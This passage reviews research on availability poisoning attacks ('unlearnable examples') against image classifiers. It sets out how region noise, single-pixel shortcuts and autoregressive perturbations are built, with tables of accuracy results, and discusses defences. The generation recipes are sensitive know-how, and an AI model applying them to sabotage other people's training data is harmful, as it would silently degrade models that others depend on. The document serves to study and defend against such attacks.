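To make region noise, they divide the image into $n$ blocks. For each block and colour channel, they choose $+8/255$ or $-8/255$ by coin flip and give every pixel in the block that value. The sixteen-region version closely resembles LSP noise, except that LSP noise varies from image to image.

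The researchers make low-frequency noise with the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a weighted sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. They draw random weights for the $n \times n$ lowest-frequency waves in each colour channel, set the other weights to zero and convert the result back into pixels. A small $n$ gives smooth blobs of colour.

The table lines the two families up by how many random values each draws per colour channel, which is the number of blocks or waves. Each cell gives peak accuracy and then final accuracy:

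| Random values per channel | Region noise | Low-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.83% / 74.79% | |
| 2 | 34.96% / 31.14% | |
| 4 | 24.51% / 11.45% | 53.51% / 45.36% |
| 9 | | 43.36% / 42.71% |
| 16 | 24.54% / 20.32% | 48.59% / 48.59% |
| 25 | | 47.16% / 29.12% |
| 36 | | 51.04% / 39.40% |
| 49 | | 53.72% / 32.74% |
| 64 | 33.21% / 13.00% | 75.96% / 41.54% |
| 128 | 44.26% / 12.22% | |
| 1,024 | 66.58% / 11.64% | |

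The recipe suggests two reasons why noise with a single region does little harm. First, three coin flips allow only eight tints, so some of the ten classes must share one. On average, only about six different tints turn up. However fast a network learns, it cannot identify the class from a pattern that several classes share. With two regions there are 64 possible patterns, and the chance that at least two classes share one is still about 50%. Four regions allow 4,096 patterns, which makes sharing unlikely. Second, a uniform shift of 8/255 is small compared with how much photographs already differ in brightness.

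Peak accuracy rises again beyond sixteen regions. At 1,024 regions, each block is a single pixel and the noise is ordinary class-wise random noise. It still ruins the network eventually, but late enough that early stopping helps. This half of the sweep fits poorly with the paper's main claim. The researchers judge from their training curves that networks generally learn noise faster when it has more regions, yet peak accuracy rises by 42 points between 16 and 1,024 regions. They describe four and sixteen regions as a sweet spot, which is fair but doesn't explain the rise.

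Low-frequency noise fits the claim better, since networks seem to learn it more slowly as the number of waves grows, and the peaks mostly rise too. But it is much weaker than region noise with the same number of random values, so the number of values needed to describe a pattern does not determine how much damage it does. Region noise has sharp edges, which small convolutional filters can easily detect. It also changes every pixel value by the full 8/255, whereas a cosine wave that peaks at 8/255 has at most about 70% of the L2 norm. A sum of many waves, scaled down until its highest crest fits the budget, usually has less. Low-frequency noise may be weaker partly because it changes the images less.

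In the later paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave every kind of noise the same $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and tried nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Final accuracy averaged 18.73% for block noise with sixteen regions and 22.89% with four, with standard deviations of 5.52 and 7.6 points. For plain class-wise random noise, the average was 33.39% and the standard deviation 31.24 points. Blocks are therefore much more reliable, although people can sometimes notice them. At half the budget, blocks are much less effective, and final accuracy rises to 47.35% with sixteen regions and 57.48% with four.

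### What the correlation can prove

Speed and peak accuracy are correlated across the 25 datasets, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Peak accuracy averages 47% for the fifteen datasets with class-wise noise (the fourteen synthetic ones and class-wise error-minimizing noise) and 68% for the ten with sample-wise noise. A pattern that is identical in every image of a class is probably also quicker to learn. These differences between the two groups could produce a correlation across all 25 datasets even if speed made no difference within either group.

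Any collection that mixes effective and ineffective noise will also tend to show some correlation between learning speed and damage. When the noise has no effect, the network learns the images at the usual pace and reaches the usual accuracy, so the dataset counts as slow and harmless. The more interesting claim is that, among patterns that work, the faster ones do more damage. Testing it would require changing the speed while keeping the type and strength of the noise the same. The region sweep comes closest to this, but in its upper half the trend is the opposite of the claimed one. The speed measure is also coarse, because nearly 85% of the datasets reached the threshold by epoch 10.

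Sandoval-Segura's group designed autoregressive noise, in which each pixel value is a fixed linear combination of its neighbours, on the principle that noise works best when it is easy to classify. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained with this noise had a final accuracy of 17.18%, but its accuracy peaked at 65.70%, a higher peak than with error-maximizing noise. A network can therefore learn about the images first even when the noise is easy to classify on its own.

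The 2022 study gives more convincing evidence that error-maximizing noise can fool trained networks reliably without doing much damage as training data. One attack recoloured and slightly warped each image as well as adding noise. It fooled four networks trained on clean data 91.13% of the time on average, almost the same as the 250-step attack (91.70%). But a ResNet-18 trained on the recoloured and warped images reached a final accuracy of 80.00%, compared with 8.15% for the 250-step attack. More optimization did not reliably increase the damage either, since 100 steps gave a lower peak accuracy (45.02%) than 250. Adversarial noise may also do its damage through a different mechanism from a planted pattern, in which case one measure of learning speed would not suit both.

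### Patterns that people can see

An attacker can also start from a pattern that is obviously easy to learn and worry less about hiding it. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, tried three:

- **Bright pixels.** Each class gets a random set of colour values, which the attacker turns up to maximum brightness in every image of the class. In the sparsest version, this changes about 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.
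- **Watermarks.** The attacker numbers the classes and overlays the number in half-transparent handwritten digits. Every airplane carries a zero, but each zero comes from a different sample of handwriting.
- **Brightness changes.** The attacker lightens or darkens random overlapping squares, by 10% each time in the standard version, using the same squares for every image of a class.

Each of these kept a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 40%, even with the best of several learning rates and random seeds. An optimized attack from an earlier paper by Fowl's group allowed up to 60%. With clean training data, the researchers' networks reached only a little above 70%, far below the usual 94%, so these numbers are not comparable with those from other studies. On ImageNet, the bright pixels and the watermarks kept accuracy below 30%, compared with well over 50% for clean training data.

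The watermarks are the most informative of the three because no fixed pattern repeats. The network has to recognize a handwritten digit, which is a nontrivial task but much easier than recognizing an airplane. Apparently a shortcut only has to be easier to learn than the objects in the images. But the watermarks are far more prominent than ordinary perturbations, so they don't show that a faint pattern of this kind would work.

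Adding random noise or using aggressive augmentation did not protect a model against the bright pixels. Augmentation did protect against the brightness changes. The researchers suggest making those changes stronger, which also makes them easier to see.

### A single pixel

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, reduced the pattern to one pixel per image. All images of a class get the same colour in the same place. To choose the place $q$ and the colour $c$ for a class, the attacker measures how far each of its images $x$ is from that colour at that place, adding up the three colour channels:

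$$D(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} |x_j(q) - c_j|$$

The attacker then picks the combination with the highest ratio of the mean of $D$ to its variance over the class. A high mean makes the new pixel stand out, and a low variance makes it do so in nearly every image. For example, if airplane photos almost always had pale sky in one corner, a black pixel there would have a high ratio. To keep the search short, each channel of $c$ is either 0 or 1, which leaves eight colours at 1,024 places, or 8,192 candidates. The whole procedure takes about 30 seconds and doesn't use a surrogate network.

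A one-pixel change falls outside the usual norm budget because it can move a colour value by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the limit of 8. Its $\ell_2$ norm can reach $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, almost the same as the 1.74 for noise that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, therefore give it a separate budget of one changed pixel.

A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.56%, compared with 19.58% for error-minimizing noise, and a DenseNet-121 scored 11.45%. Small vision transformers, which do not depend on convolution in the same way, scored about 18%. More capacity didn't help, as networks with 0.37 million to 146 million weights all scored between 14% and 22%.

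The damage a single pixel does depends heavily on its place and colour. When Wu and colleagues picked both at random, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Accuracy was 46.22% when they kept the chosen place but varied the colour, and 85.34% when they kept the chosen colour but varied the place, which is almost harmless. To do damage, even a single pixel therefore has to be consistent and stand out from what photographs normally contain.

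The attack also resists some defences and not others, as these accuracies for ResNet-18 show:

| Victim's training method | Clean images | Error-minimizing noise | One pixel | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 19.58% | 15.56% | 16.67% |
| Cutout (blanks out a random square) | 94.77% | 25.83% | 61.68% | 24.38% |
| RandAugment (random image edits) | 94.91% | 51.66% | 71.18% | 39.62% |
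| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 82.72% | 83.02% | 11.08% | 10.61% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | 87.68% | 71.00% | 43.26% | |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 2 | 73.45% | 74.51% | 73.70% | |

With a budget of 8/255 per value, adversarial training can cancel error-minimizing noise, which has the same limit, but it can barely reduce the much larger change that the one-pixel attack makes. An $\ell_2$ budget lets the victim concentrate the whole perturbation on one pixel. The attack stops working at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, which exceeds the 1.73 that the attacker can use. The attack's resistance to adversarial training therefore comes mostly from a mismatch between two ways of measuring the size of a change. It doesn't show that the shortcut is unusually hard to remove, and Cutout removes it from some images by covering the pixel.

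Combining the pixel with error-minimizing noise covers both weaknesses reasonably well. However, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) lists One-Pixel Shortcut among the attacks that newer defences can overcome, and proposes combining spatial and colour patterns.

The speed at which networks learn the pixel may explain why peak accuracy stays low, but something else must explain why a network stops using features it already has. Wu and colleagues report that every network they tried reached very high training accuracy on the one-pixel images within several epochs, much sooner than on clean data. When the ResNet-18 first got 90% of its training images right, its weights had moved much less from their starting values than they do in clean training. Both results fit the idea that networks learn the pattern before they have learned much about the images. But Wu and colleagues also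 took a ResNet-18 that had already learned useful features from clean CIFAR-10 and continued its training on the one-pixel images, and it too ended up performing badly on clean images.

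## How do autoregressive perturbations work?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generate a different autoregressive (AR) perturbation for every image, whereas coloured blocks and single bright pixels are the same in every image of a class. The AR perturbations of a class share only a rule that relates each pixel value to the values next to it. The noise looks like an irregular texture to a person, but a small convolutional filter can detect whether the pixel values follow the rule at every position.

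### A rule that a filter can check

Statisticians use autoregressive processes to describe series in which each value depends on earlier ones:

$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_p x_{t-p} + \epsilon_t$$

The coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$ are the weights on the previous $p$ values, and $\epsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance at each step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the disturbance to zero, so the first $p$ values determine all the others.

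Suppose $p = 2$ and both coefficients are 0.5, so each value is the average of the two before it. Starting from 1 and −1, the sequence continues 0, −0.5, −0.25, −0.375 and approaches −1/3. Other starting values give a different sequence that follows the same rule.

We can test whether a sequence obeys this rule by sliding the filter (0.5, 0.5, −1) along it, multiplying three neighbouring values by the three entries and adding the results. The first three values give $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) - 0 = 0$. The next three give $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 = 0$. If the sequence obeys the rule, the result is zero at every position, whatever the starting values, because the filter subtracts each actual value from the value given by the rule.

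A filter for a different rule usually does not return zero. For example, applying the filter (1.5, −0.5, −1) to the same sequence gives $1.5 \times 1 + 0.5 - 0 = 2$ at the first position, then −1, 0.5 and −0.25.

The paper's lemma states this in general. For any noise that an AR process generates, there is a linear filter, the same at every position, that returns zero throughout. The proof only rearranges the definition of $x_t$:

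$$\beta_p x_{t-p} + \dots + \beta_1 x_{t-1} - x_t = 0$$

The filter therefore consists of the coefficients, starting with the one for the oldest value, followed by −1. If the attacker multiplies all the noise by a constant $c$, the filter returns $c \times 0 = 0$, so noise that has been shrunk to fit a norm budget still follows the rule.

### From a sequence to an image

An image has two dimensions, so the rule has to predict each pixel value from neighbours above it as well as beside it. For a 32-by-32 image, the method works as follows:

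1. Take an empty 36-by-36 grid and fill its first two rows and first two columns with random values from a normal distribution.
2. Place a 3-by-3 window in the top left corner. Eight of its nine cells already hold values. Compute the ninth, at the bottom right, as a weighted sum of the other eight.
3. Move the window one cell to the right and do the same again, row by row, until the grid is full. Each new value feeds into later ones.
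4. Repeat this for the other two colour channels, using a separate set of eight coefficients for each.
5. Cut off the first four rows and columns.
6. Scale the three channels together to an $\ell_2$ norm of exactly 1, add them to the image and clip any colour value that leaves the valid range.

Laid out in the window, the matching filter is

$$\begin{bmatrix} \beta_8 & \beta_7 & \beta_6 \\ \beta_5 & \beta_4 & \beta_3 \\ \beta_2 & \beta_1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

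In the first process the paper lists, the pixel directly above the new one has the largest weight, 0.3464, while its left neighbour has only 0.0590. Each class needs three such processes, so the paper's "ten AR processes" are thirty processes in total.

Step 5 removes the random start plus two more rows and columns. The lemma doesn't need this cropping, since the rule already holds in every window of the full grid. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found by trial that the extra cropping made the attack stronger and the noise harder to see. A careful viewer can still make out a checkered blue pattern in the background of one of their examples, a photo of a horse.

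All the variation in the noise within a class comes from step 1, which draws 140 random values per channel, or 420 per image. Any set of starting values is as likely as its negative, and flipping their signs flips the sign of every later value. The noise of a class therefore averages out to zero, so a victim can't find it by averaging the images of the class, although that is enough to expose class-wise noise.

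### Searching for dissimilar rules

The attacker still has to choose coefficients, and most random choices are useless. For example, starting from 1 and −1, the rule behind the second filter above, (1.5, −0.5, −1), produces 2, −2.5, 4.25 and values that keep growing in magnitude. Noise like this would be concentrated at the bottom right of an image.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore search for coefficients at random. They draw eight from a normal distribution, divide each by their sum so that they add up to one, and generate noise from three random starts. If the noise diverges from any start, they discard the coefficients and draw again.

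They then check that the new rule differs enough from those already in the collection. In the pseudocode, they run each earlier filter over the new noise, set negative outputs to zero and add up the rest. They reject the new rule if any total is below a threshold, because this means an earlier filter nearly cancels the new noise. (The main text describes the reverse, running the new filter over old noise.) The threshold is 10 for a dataset with ten classes and 3 for CIFAR-100, where the collection must cover a hundred classes.

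The researchers found that autoregressive processes are much less likely to diverge when their coefficients add up to one. This constraint also makes the entries of each filter sum to zero, so the filter outputs zero on any region of uniform colour in a photograph.

The noise has to keep fluctuating across the whole image. Noise that dies away quickly leaves most of the image unperturbed, which is why the researchers did not use the known mathematical conditions for convergence. Noise that settles at a nonzero constant, as the sequence in the example does, is no better. Every filter returns zero on a constant, so a flat region cannot be used to identify the rule that produced it. The researchers suggest that a larger window or more coefficients might make the noise settle more slowly.

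### A classifier that needs no training

To show that AR noise is simple despite its appearance, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a convolutional network by hand that identifies the process behind a piece of noise. It has three layers:

- **Convolution.** Ten 3-by-3 filters, one for each process, slide over the noise. A ReLU then sets negative outputs to zero.
- **Max-pooling.** For each filter, the network keeps only the largest of the 30 by 30 outputs.
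- **Linear layer.** The score of each class is 1 minus that largest output.

The matching filter returns zero everywhere, so its class scores 1. Every other filter returns a positive value somewhere, so its class scores less than 1. In the one-dimensional example, the two filters' largest outputs are 0 and 2, so their classes score 1 and −1. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities and gives the correct class 88%.

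The researchers generated 5,000 pieces of noise from each of ten processes, and the network classified all 50,000 correctly without any training. A linear model that reads the raw pixel values cannot do this. In a later paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the same network as having two layers, presumably because max-pooling has no weights.

Scaling the noise changes the margin between the class scores but not which class scores highest. If the attacker makes the noise in the example a hundred times weaker, the scores become 1 and 0.98, and the correct class gets a probability of only 50.5%. A trained network would need much larger weights to be as confident as before. The paper's remark that AR patterns stay highly separable at any size is correct about which class scores highest but overstates the margin.

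### From bare noise to photographs

The hand-built network takes only noise as input, whereas a victim trains on photographs with noise added. Because filters are linear, the output for a perturbed photo is the output for the clean photo plus the output for the noise. The matching filter outputs zero for the noise, so its output is the same as for the clean photo, apart from the effect of any clipped values. The filters for the other nine classes also respond to the noise.

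The difference should be easiest to detect in smooth areas such as sky, where the photograph itself adds almost nothing. In fur or leaves, the photograph will usually hide it. The hand-built network would probably fail on perturbed photographs, because one sharp edge anywhere is enough to give every filter a large maximum. Halving the noise halves the extra response but leaves the photograph's contribution unchanged, so the lemma cannot guarantee that faint noise remains detectable, and finding out whether it does requires training a real network.

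Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on images with AR noise. They added noise picked at random from the training set to clean test images, so the noise was usually made for a different class than the image's own. The network predicted the noise's class 99.52% of the time. An ordinary network therefore learns to recognize AR noise in a photograph without being given the filters.

The network does not seem to learn AR noise quickly, however. Liu and colleagues also compared the weight updates computed from perturbed images with those computed from their clean copies. A similarity of 1 means that both updates point in the same direction, which suggests that the network is still learning from the image content. With AR noise, the similarity was at least 0.97 in each of the first four epochs and fell to 0.34 in the fifth. With LSP, it was already 0.21 in the first. Of the eight attacks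 compared, AR noise kept the updates aligned the longest.

This fits the high peak accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured for AR noise. It fits less well with the original paper, which suggests, based on the breadth of its results, that AR noise creates the most easily learned link between images and labels. The hand-built network proves that good weights for recognizing the noise exist, but this is little evidence of how soon training finds them. AR noise appears to be a shortcut that networks find somewhat late and then rely on almost completely.

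### How much damage AR noise does

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with AR noise scored 11.75% on clean test images, compared with 93.62% after clean training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reused the same ten sets of coefficients on SVHN, where accuracy fell from 96.40% to 6.77%, and on STL-10, where it fell from 83.65% to 11.65%. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, each 96 by 96 pixels. For these larger images, the researchers used an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 instead of 1, which keeps the average change per colour value the same, at about 4.6/255. For CIFAR-100 they searched for a hundred new sets, and accuracy dropped from 75.30% to 4.24%.

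Nothing about the noise depends on the photographs except their size and labels, so this reuse was to be expected if the method worked at all. Block noise with sixteen regions doesn't depend on them either, and it did slightly more damage on SVHN (6.39%) and CIFAR-100 (2.99%). AR noise stands out more when the victim changes the training method or the attacker has a smaller budget. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-18 except in the last column:

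| Noise | Crops and flips | With Cutout | With CutMix | With Mixup | Half the budget | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 11.75% | 11.90% | 11.23% | 11.40% | 14.28% | 19.66% |
| Error-maximizing | 16.84% | 18.86% | 21.45% | 30.52% | 25.04% | 41.70% |
| Error-minimizing | 26.94% | 29.38% | 25.04% | 43.36% | 48.07% | 40.95% |
| Sixteen blocks | 15.75% | 19.61% | 16.67% | 20.81% | 47.35% | 25.49% |

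(CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and Mixup blends two whole images. Both mix the labels in the same proportion.)

Halving the noise budget raised accuracy by 2.53 points, compared with 31.6 points for the sixteen blocks. This is the best evidence that making AR noise fainter does little to hide it, at least down to half the budget.

The lemma explains why Cutout and CutMix make so little difference. Both leave most 3-by-3 windows intact, and the filter cancels the noise equally well in any intact window. The researchers explain the Mixup result in the same way, arguing that Mixup only scales pixels. This explanation is incomplete, because Mixup also adds a second image with its own noise, usually from another class. The filter for the first image's class cancels that class's noise but leaves some of the other's. Applying both classes' filters in sequence would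 cancel both. A deep network has enough layers to do this, but nobody has shown that networks do.

Six convolutional networks trained on data with AR noise had accuracies ranging from 9.24% for GoogLeNet to 15.17% for MobileNet. On every network except DenseNet, AR noise lowered accuracy more than the other five kinds of noise tested. On DenseNet, class-wise random noise lowered accuracy to 9.96%, compared with 14.90% for AR noise. The researchers suspect that GoogLeNet is affected most because it combines filters of several sizes, but they did not test this.

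AR noise harmed the vision transformer more than any of the other kinds of noise did. The researchers call this result surprising, and the design gives no reason to expect it, since they built the noise for convolutional filters.

The choice of optimizer had little effect on accuracy with AR noise. Over the nine training set-ups that gave erratic results for class-wise random noise, accuracy averaged 12.23%, with a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points.

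### Reading the comparison with care

Two tables in the paper give conflicting results for the two optimized attacks. In the table of datasets, error-maximizing noise leaves CIFAR-10 accuracy at 26.94% and error-minimizing noise at 16.84%. In the table of networks, the two numbers are swapped. The table of datasets is almost certainly wrong, because the augmentation results match the table of networks. The text does too: it reports that Mixup raises accuracy by 13.68 points with error-maximizing noise, which is the difference between 16.84% and 30.52%. AR noise is more effective than both attacks either way, but the order of the other two depends on which table is used.

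The choice of budget has a larger effect on the ranking. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave every attack an $\ell_2$ norm of 1, well below the 1.74 that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. Error-maximizing noise lowered accuracy to 6.25% in Fowl's experiments under the usual limit, but only to 16.84% under this smaller budget. AR noise does worse under the usual limit, because a few of its values are much larger than the rest and exceed 8/255. Clipping them would break the autoregressive rule, so the researchers shrank the whole perturbation until its largest value fit. That version lowered accuracy to 20.49%, about the same as Huang and colleagues got with error-minimizing noise and well above Fowl's figure. AR noise therefore beats the optimized attacks under an $\ell_2$ budget but not under the usual limit. The researchers think a different search for coefficients could improve the result.

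The error-minimizing noise in this comparison also seems unusually weak. It left CIFAR-100 accuracy practically undamaged at 74.58%, whereas Huang and colleagues reported 14.81% for sample-wise noise.

Later tests confirm that AR noise is strong, though usually slightly weaker than the first paper reported. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 13.77% with a ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues got 17.57% with crops and flips, and between 10.57% and 15.87% when they added Cutout, CutMix or Mixup.

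Liu's other augmentations give some idea of what the network relies on. Shuffling the colour channels left accuracy at 14.25%, whereas converting the images to grayscale raised it to 38.38%. This makes sense if the network checks the rule within each channel. Shuffling moves each channel's noise elsewhere but doesn't alter it. Grayscale conversion adds three kinds of noise together, and the sum obeys none of the three rules. (Three filters in a row would still cancel it, which may be why much of the damage remains.)

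Rotation is harder to explain this way. It changes the directions in which each pixel's neighbours lie, so the original filter should stop returning zero, yet accuracy was only 11.31%. Either the network learns many versions of each filter, or it recognizes the texture of the noise more loosely than the lemma would require. The network must already do something similar for ordinary mirroring, since a mirrored image needs a mirrored filter.

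Adversarial training works against AR noise, as it does against most of these attacks. Accuracy was 33.22% when the victim used an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.125, and 57.08% with a budget of 0.25. With 0.5, half the attacker's budget, it reached 81.27%, the same as adversarial training achieves on clean images. JPEG compression also removes most of the effect.

### The cost of generating the noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe AR perturbations as "cheap to generate" because they need no surrogate network, no optimization and no GPU. Liu and colleagues timed the published code on CIFAR-10 and got a different impression:

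| Attack | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| LSP | 2.5 |
| Error-minimizing | 1,650 |
| Autoregressive | 15,230 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 40,140 |

More than four hours for AR noise is about nine times as long as for error-minimizing noise, which does train a surrogate.

Filling the grids requires 1,156 new values per channel, or about 173 million for all 50,000 images, and each value takes eight multiplications. A modern processor can do that many multiplications in seconds. The measured time corresponds to only about 11,000 values per second, which is typical of a program that computes them one at a time in a slow loop. Values within one grid must be computed in order, but a program can fill thousands of grids in parallel, so the method could probably run much faster than the published implementation.

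Reported generation times also vary widely between laboratories. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports half an hour for targeted error-maximizing noise, which took Liu and colleagues eleven hours. Zhang and colleagues classify AR noise as a "gradient-free" shortcut that depends on neither data nor model, which is safer than saying it takes little compute.

The search for coefficients took roughly 11 additional hours on a single CPU for ten classes and 4 on a GPU for a hundred, but an attacker needs to do it only once. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues have published their coefficients, so attackers can skip the search, but victims can download the coefficients too.

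## Must the perturbations be linearly separable?

Yu and colleagues treated linear separability as both necessary and sufficient for an availability attack, but AR noise is a counterexample. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated Yu's test with AR noise included. The linear model's training accuracy was 39.58% on AR noise, lower than the 53.88% it reached on clean CIFAR-10 images, and between 99.93% and 100% on the other attacks. Yet AR noise lowers a ResNet-18's test accuracy as much as most of the separable perturbations do.

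The recipe for AR noise guarantees that a linear model will struggle, because it makes every perturbation $\delta$ of a class exactly as likely as its negative $-\delta$. A linear model's score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot \delta + b_k$, so its scores for $\delta$ and $-\delta$ always average $b_k$. To label both of them as class $k$, the model needs $b_k$ to be larger than the constant of every other class, and only one class can have the largest constant. In each of the other nine classes, it can get at most one of every such pair right. On fresh AR noise, no linear model can therefore average more than

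$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 9 \times 50\%}{10} = 55\%$$

Sandoval-Segura's group, Hapuarachchi and Xiong, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, also fitted linear models to the perturbed images, which are what the victim trains on:

| Training data | Noise alone (Sandoval-Segura) | Noise alone (Zhu, Miao) | Images (Sandoval-Segura) | Images (Hapuarachchi) | Images (Zhu, Miao) |
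|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | | 53.94% | 48.04% | 47.99% |
| Error-minimizing | 100% | 99.32% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.37% |
| Neural tangent | 100% | 99.94% | 31.48% | 99.79% | 95.02% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 100% | 92.97% | 77.21% | 77.82% | 81.46% |
| Error-maximizing | 100% | 86.53% | 62.40% | 76.12% | 56.96% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 42.09% | 53.97% | 48.75% | 48.13% |

(The 31.48% for neural tangent noise is probably a mistake, given the other two results.)

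In all three studies, adding AR noise to the images changes how well a linear model fits them by no more than a percentage point, so the model gains almost nothing from the noise.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that "simple" describes effective perturbations better than "linearly separable", since a small convolutional network can still separate AR noise perfectly. But linearity may matter in the victim network. Liu and colleagues found that AR noise and six other attacks all make the victim more vulnerable to a one-step adversarial attack, which they take as a sign that the network has become more linear.

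### Is error-maximizing noise a second counterexample?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues list error-maximizing noise and AR noise as effective attacks with poor linear separability, close to that of clean data. This seems to contradict Yu's results, in which a linear model fitted 91.5% of the untargeted noise and 100% of the targeted noise.

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Yu fitted the noise alone, where Zhu, Miao and colleagues get 86.53%, close to Yu's 91.5%. Their description applies only to the perturbed images, where the fit drops to 56.96%. Sandoval-Segura's group found a similar gap for the targeted version, with 100% on the noise and 62.40% on the images. The noise is mostly separable, but not strongly enough for a linear model to pick it out once it is added to a photograph.

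Even for the images, the figures still range from 56.96% to the 76.12% that Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured. Differences in the linear fits can explain a few points of this gap, since the results for clean images also vary, but probably not all 19. The surrogate networks are a more likely cause, as explained below.

Error-maximizing noise is a second, weaker counterexample by the standard that matters to a victim. In the 2026 study, it raises a linear model's accuracy on the images by only nine points, yet it reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.21%, lower than seven of the other eight attacks do.

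### Why optimized noise tends to be separable

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that linearly separable noise is simply an easy solution for an optimizer to find. AR noise fits this idea because nobody optimized it. They leave the reason to future work, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) had already proved part of the answer in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*.

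They consider a two-layer network $f(x) = a^\top \sigma(Wx)$ with random weights, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. To raise the loss on an image in one step, the attacker follows the gradient, which gives the noise

$$r = -c\, y\, W^\top D_x a$$

where $c$ is a positive number. The matrix $D_x$ contains a one for every hidden unit that the image activates and a zero for every other unit. Only $D_x$ and $c$ depend on the image. About half of the units are active for any given image, so the gradients for different images add up many of the same terms, and all of them lean towards the fixed direction $W^\top a$. The dot product of that direction with $W^\top D_x a$ is about 1/2 on average, and with high probability it is positive for every image in the dataset. The label then decides whether the noise points with the shared direction or against it, and a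 linear model can read this off.

The same argument covers one step of error-minimizing noise, which is the same vector with the opposite sign. This helps explain how two attacks with opposite objectives can share a property.

The proof also covers networks that training has moved only slightly from their random weights. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.001 to keep it near its starting point. A linear model fitted the one-step noise perfectly throughout training and also did well on noise made for test images. At a learning rate of 0.1, the noise became less separable, though it was still easier to fit than clean images. The number of attack steps made little difference.

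The researchers trace the change to the network's output errors. An untrained network gives every class a similar probability, so its error depends almost entirely on the label. A trained network makes different errors on different images, so its error depends less on the label. When they softened the network's predictions while computing the noise, separability improved.

This would explain why error-maximizing noise, whose surrogate has finished training on clean images, is the least separable of the optimized attacks in the table. Researchers who train their surrogates differently should also get noise that differs in separability. The theorem covers only one gradient step on a two-layer network with two classes, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the full attacks.

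### Does more separable noise do more damage?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues ranked nine attacks by linear separability and by how much they lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.03 when they measured the separability of the noise alone and 0.28 when they measured that of the perturbed images.

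These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With only nine attacks, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance is unlikely to explain it. All nine attacks also work, with accuracies between 9.95% and 24.17%, and five kinds of noise are between 98.92% and 100% separable, so the order of those five means very little. The two attacks with poor separability, AR and error-maximizing noise, also have a large influence. Without them, the correlation for the images rises to 0.64.

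Zhu, Miao and colleagues contrast their results with a correlation of 0.78 for their own measure, which is based on mutual information. That figure includes random noise as a tenth, harmless dataset. Without the noise, the correlation for the same nine attacks is 0.70. If random noise also ranked last in separability, which seems likely, including it would raise the other two correlations to 0.30 and 0.48. Mutual information still has the higher correlation, but by a smaller margin than in the published comparison.

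Removing the linearly separable part of an attack is a more direct test than comparing rankings. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this by training a linear model on the perturbed images and computing an orthonormal basis $Q$ for its ten weight vectors. They then replaced the images $X$ with

$$X_r = (I - QQ^\top)X$$

which removes everything that lies along those ten directions, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the result:

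| Training data | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 90.16% |
| Random, class-wise | 10.03% | 90.37% |
| LSP | 25.75% | 87.99% |
| Neural tangent | 40.78% | 82.21% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56% | 65.17% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.86% | 25.83% |
| Error-maximizing | 7.96% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 13.03% |

For class-wise random noise and LSP, the linear pattern accounts for nearly all the damage. For the last three attacks, removing it hardly helps. They may still contain a harmful linear pattern that a linear model trained on whole images fails to find.

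The result for AR noise is also in dispute. Zhu, Miao and colleagues applied the same defence and reported 84.69%, close to a full recovery. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that a linear model can barely detect AR noise, since the defence can only remove what the linear model finds. Their results for error-minimizing noise (71.70%) and robust error-minimizing noise (29.61%) are much closer to the earlier ones.

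### Do linear victims escape?

Zhu, Miao and colleagues have another objection to the linear explanation. If the noise is a linear shortcut, a linear classifier should rely on it completely. But linear classifiers trained on four kinds of perturbed data scored between 32.09% and 36.60% on clean test images, compared with 39.13% after clean training.

A linear classifier has much less accuracy to lose than a ResNet-18, but that doesn't fully answer the objection. The researchers' own attack lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 9.95%, which is chance level. It lowers the linear classifier's accuracy by only 2.53 points, even though a linear model can fit 99.91% of the perturbed images.

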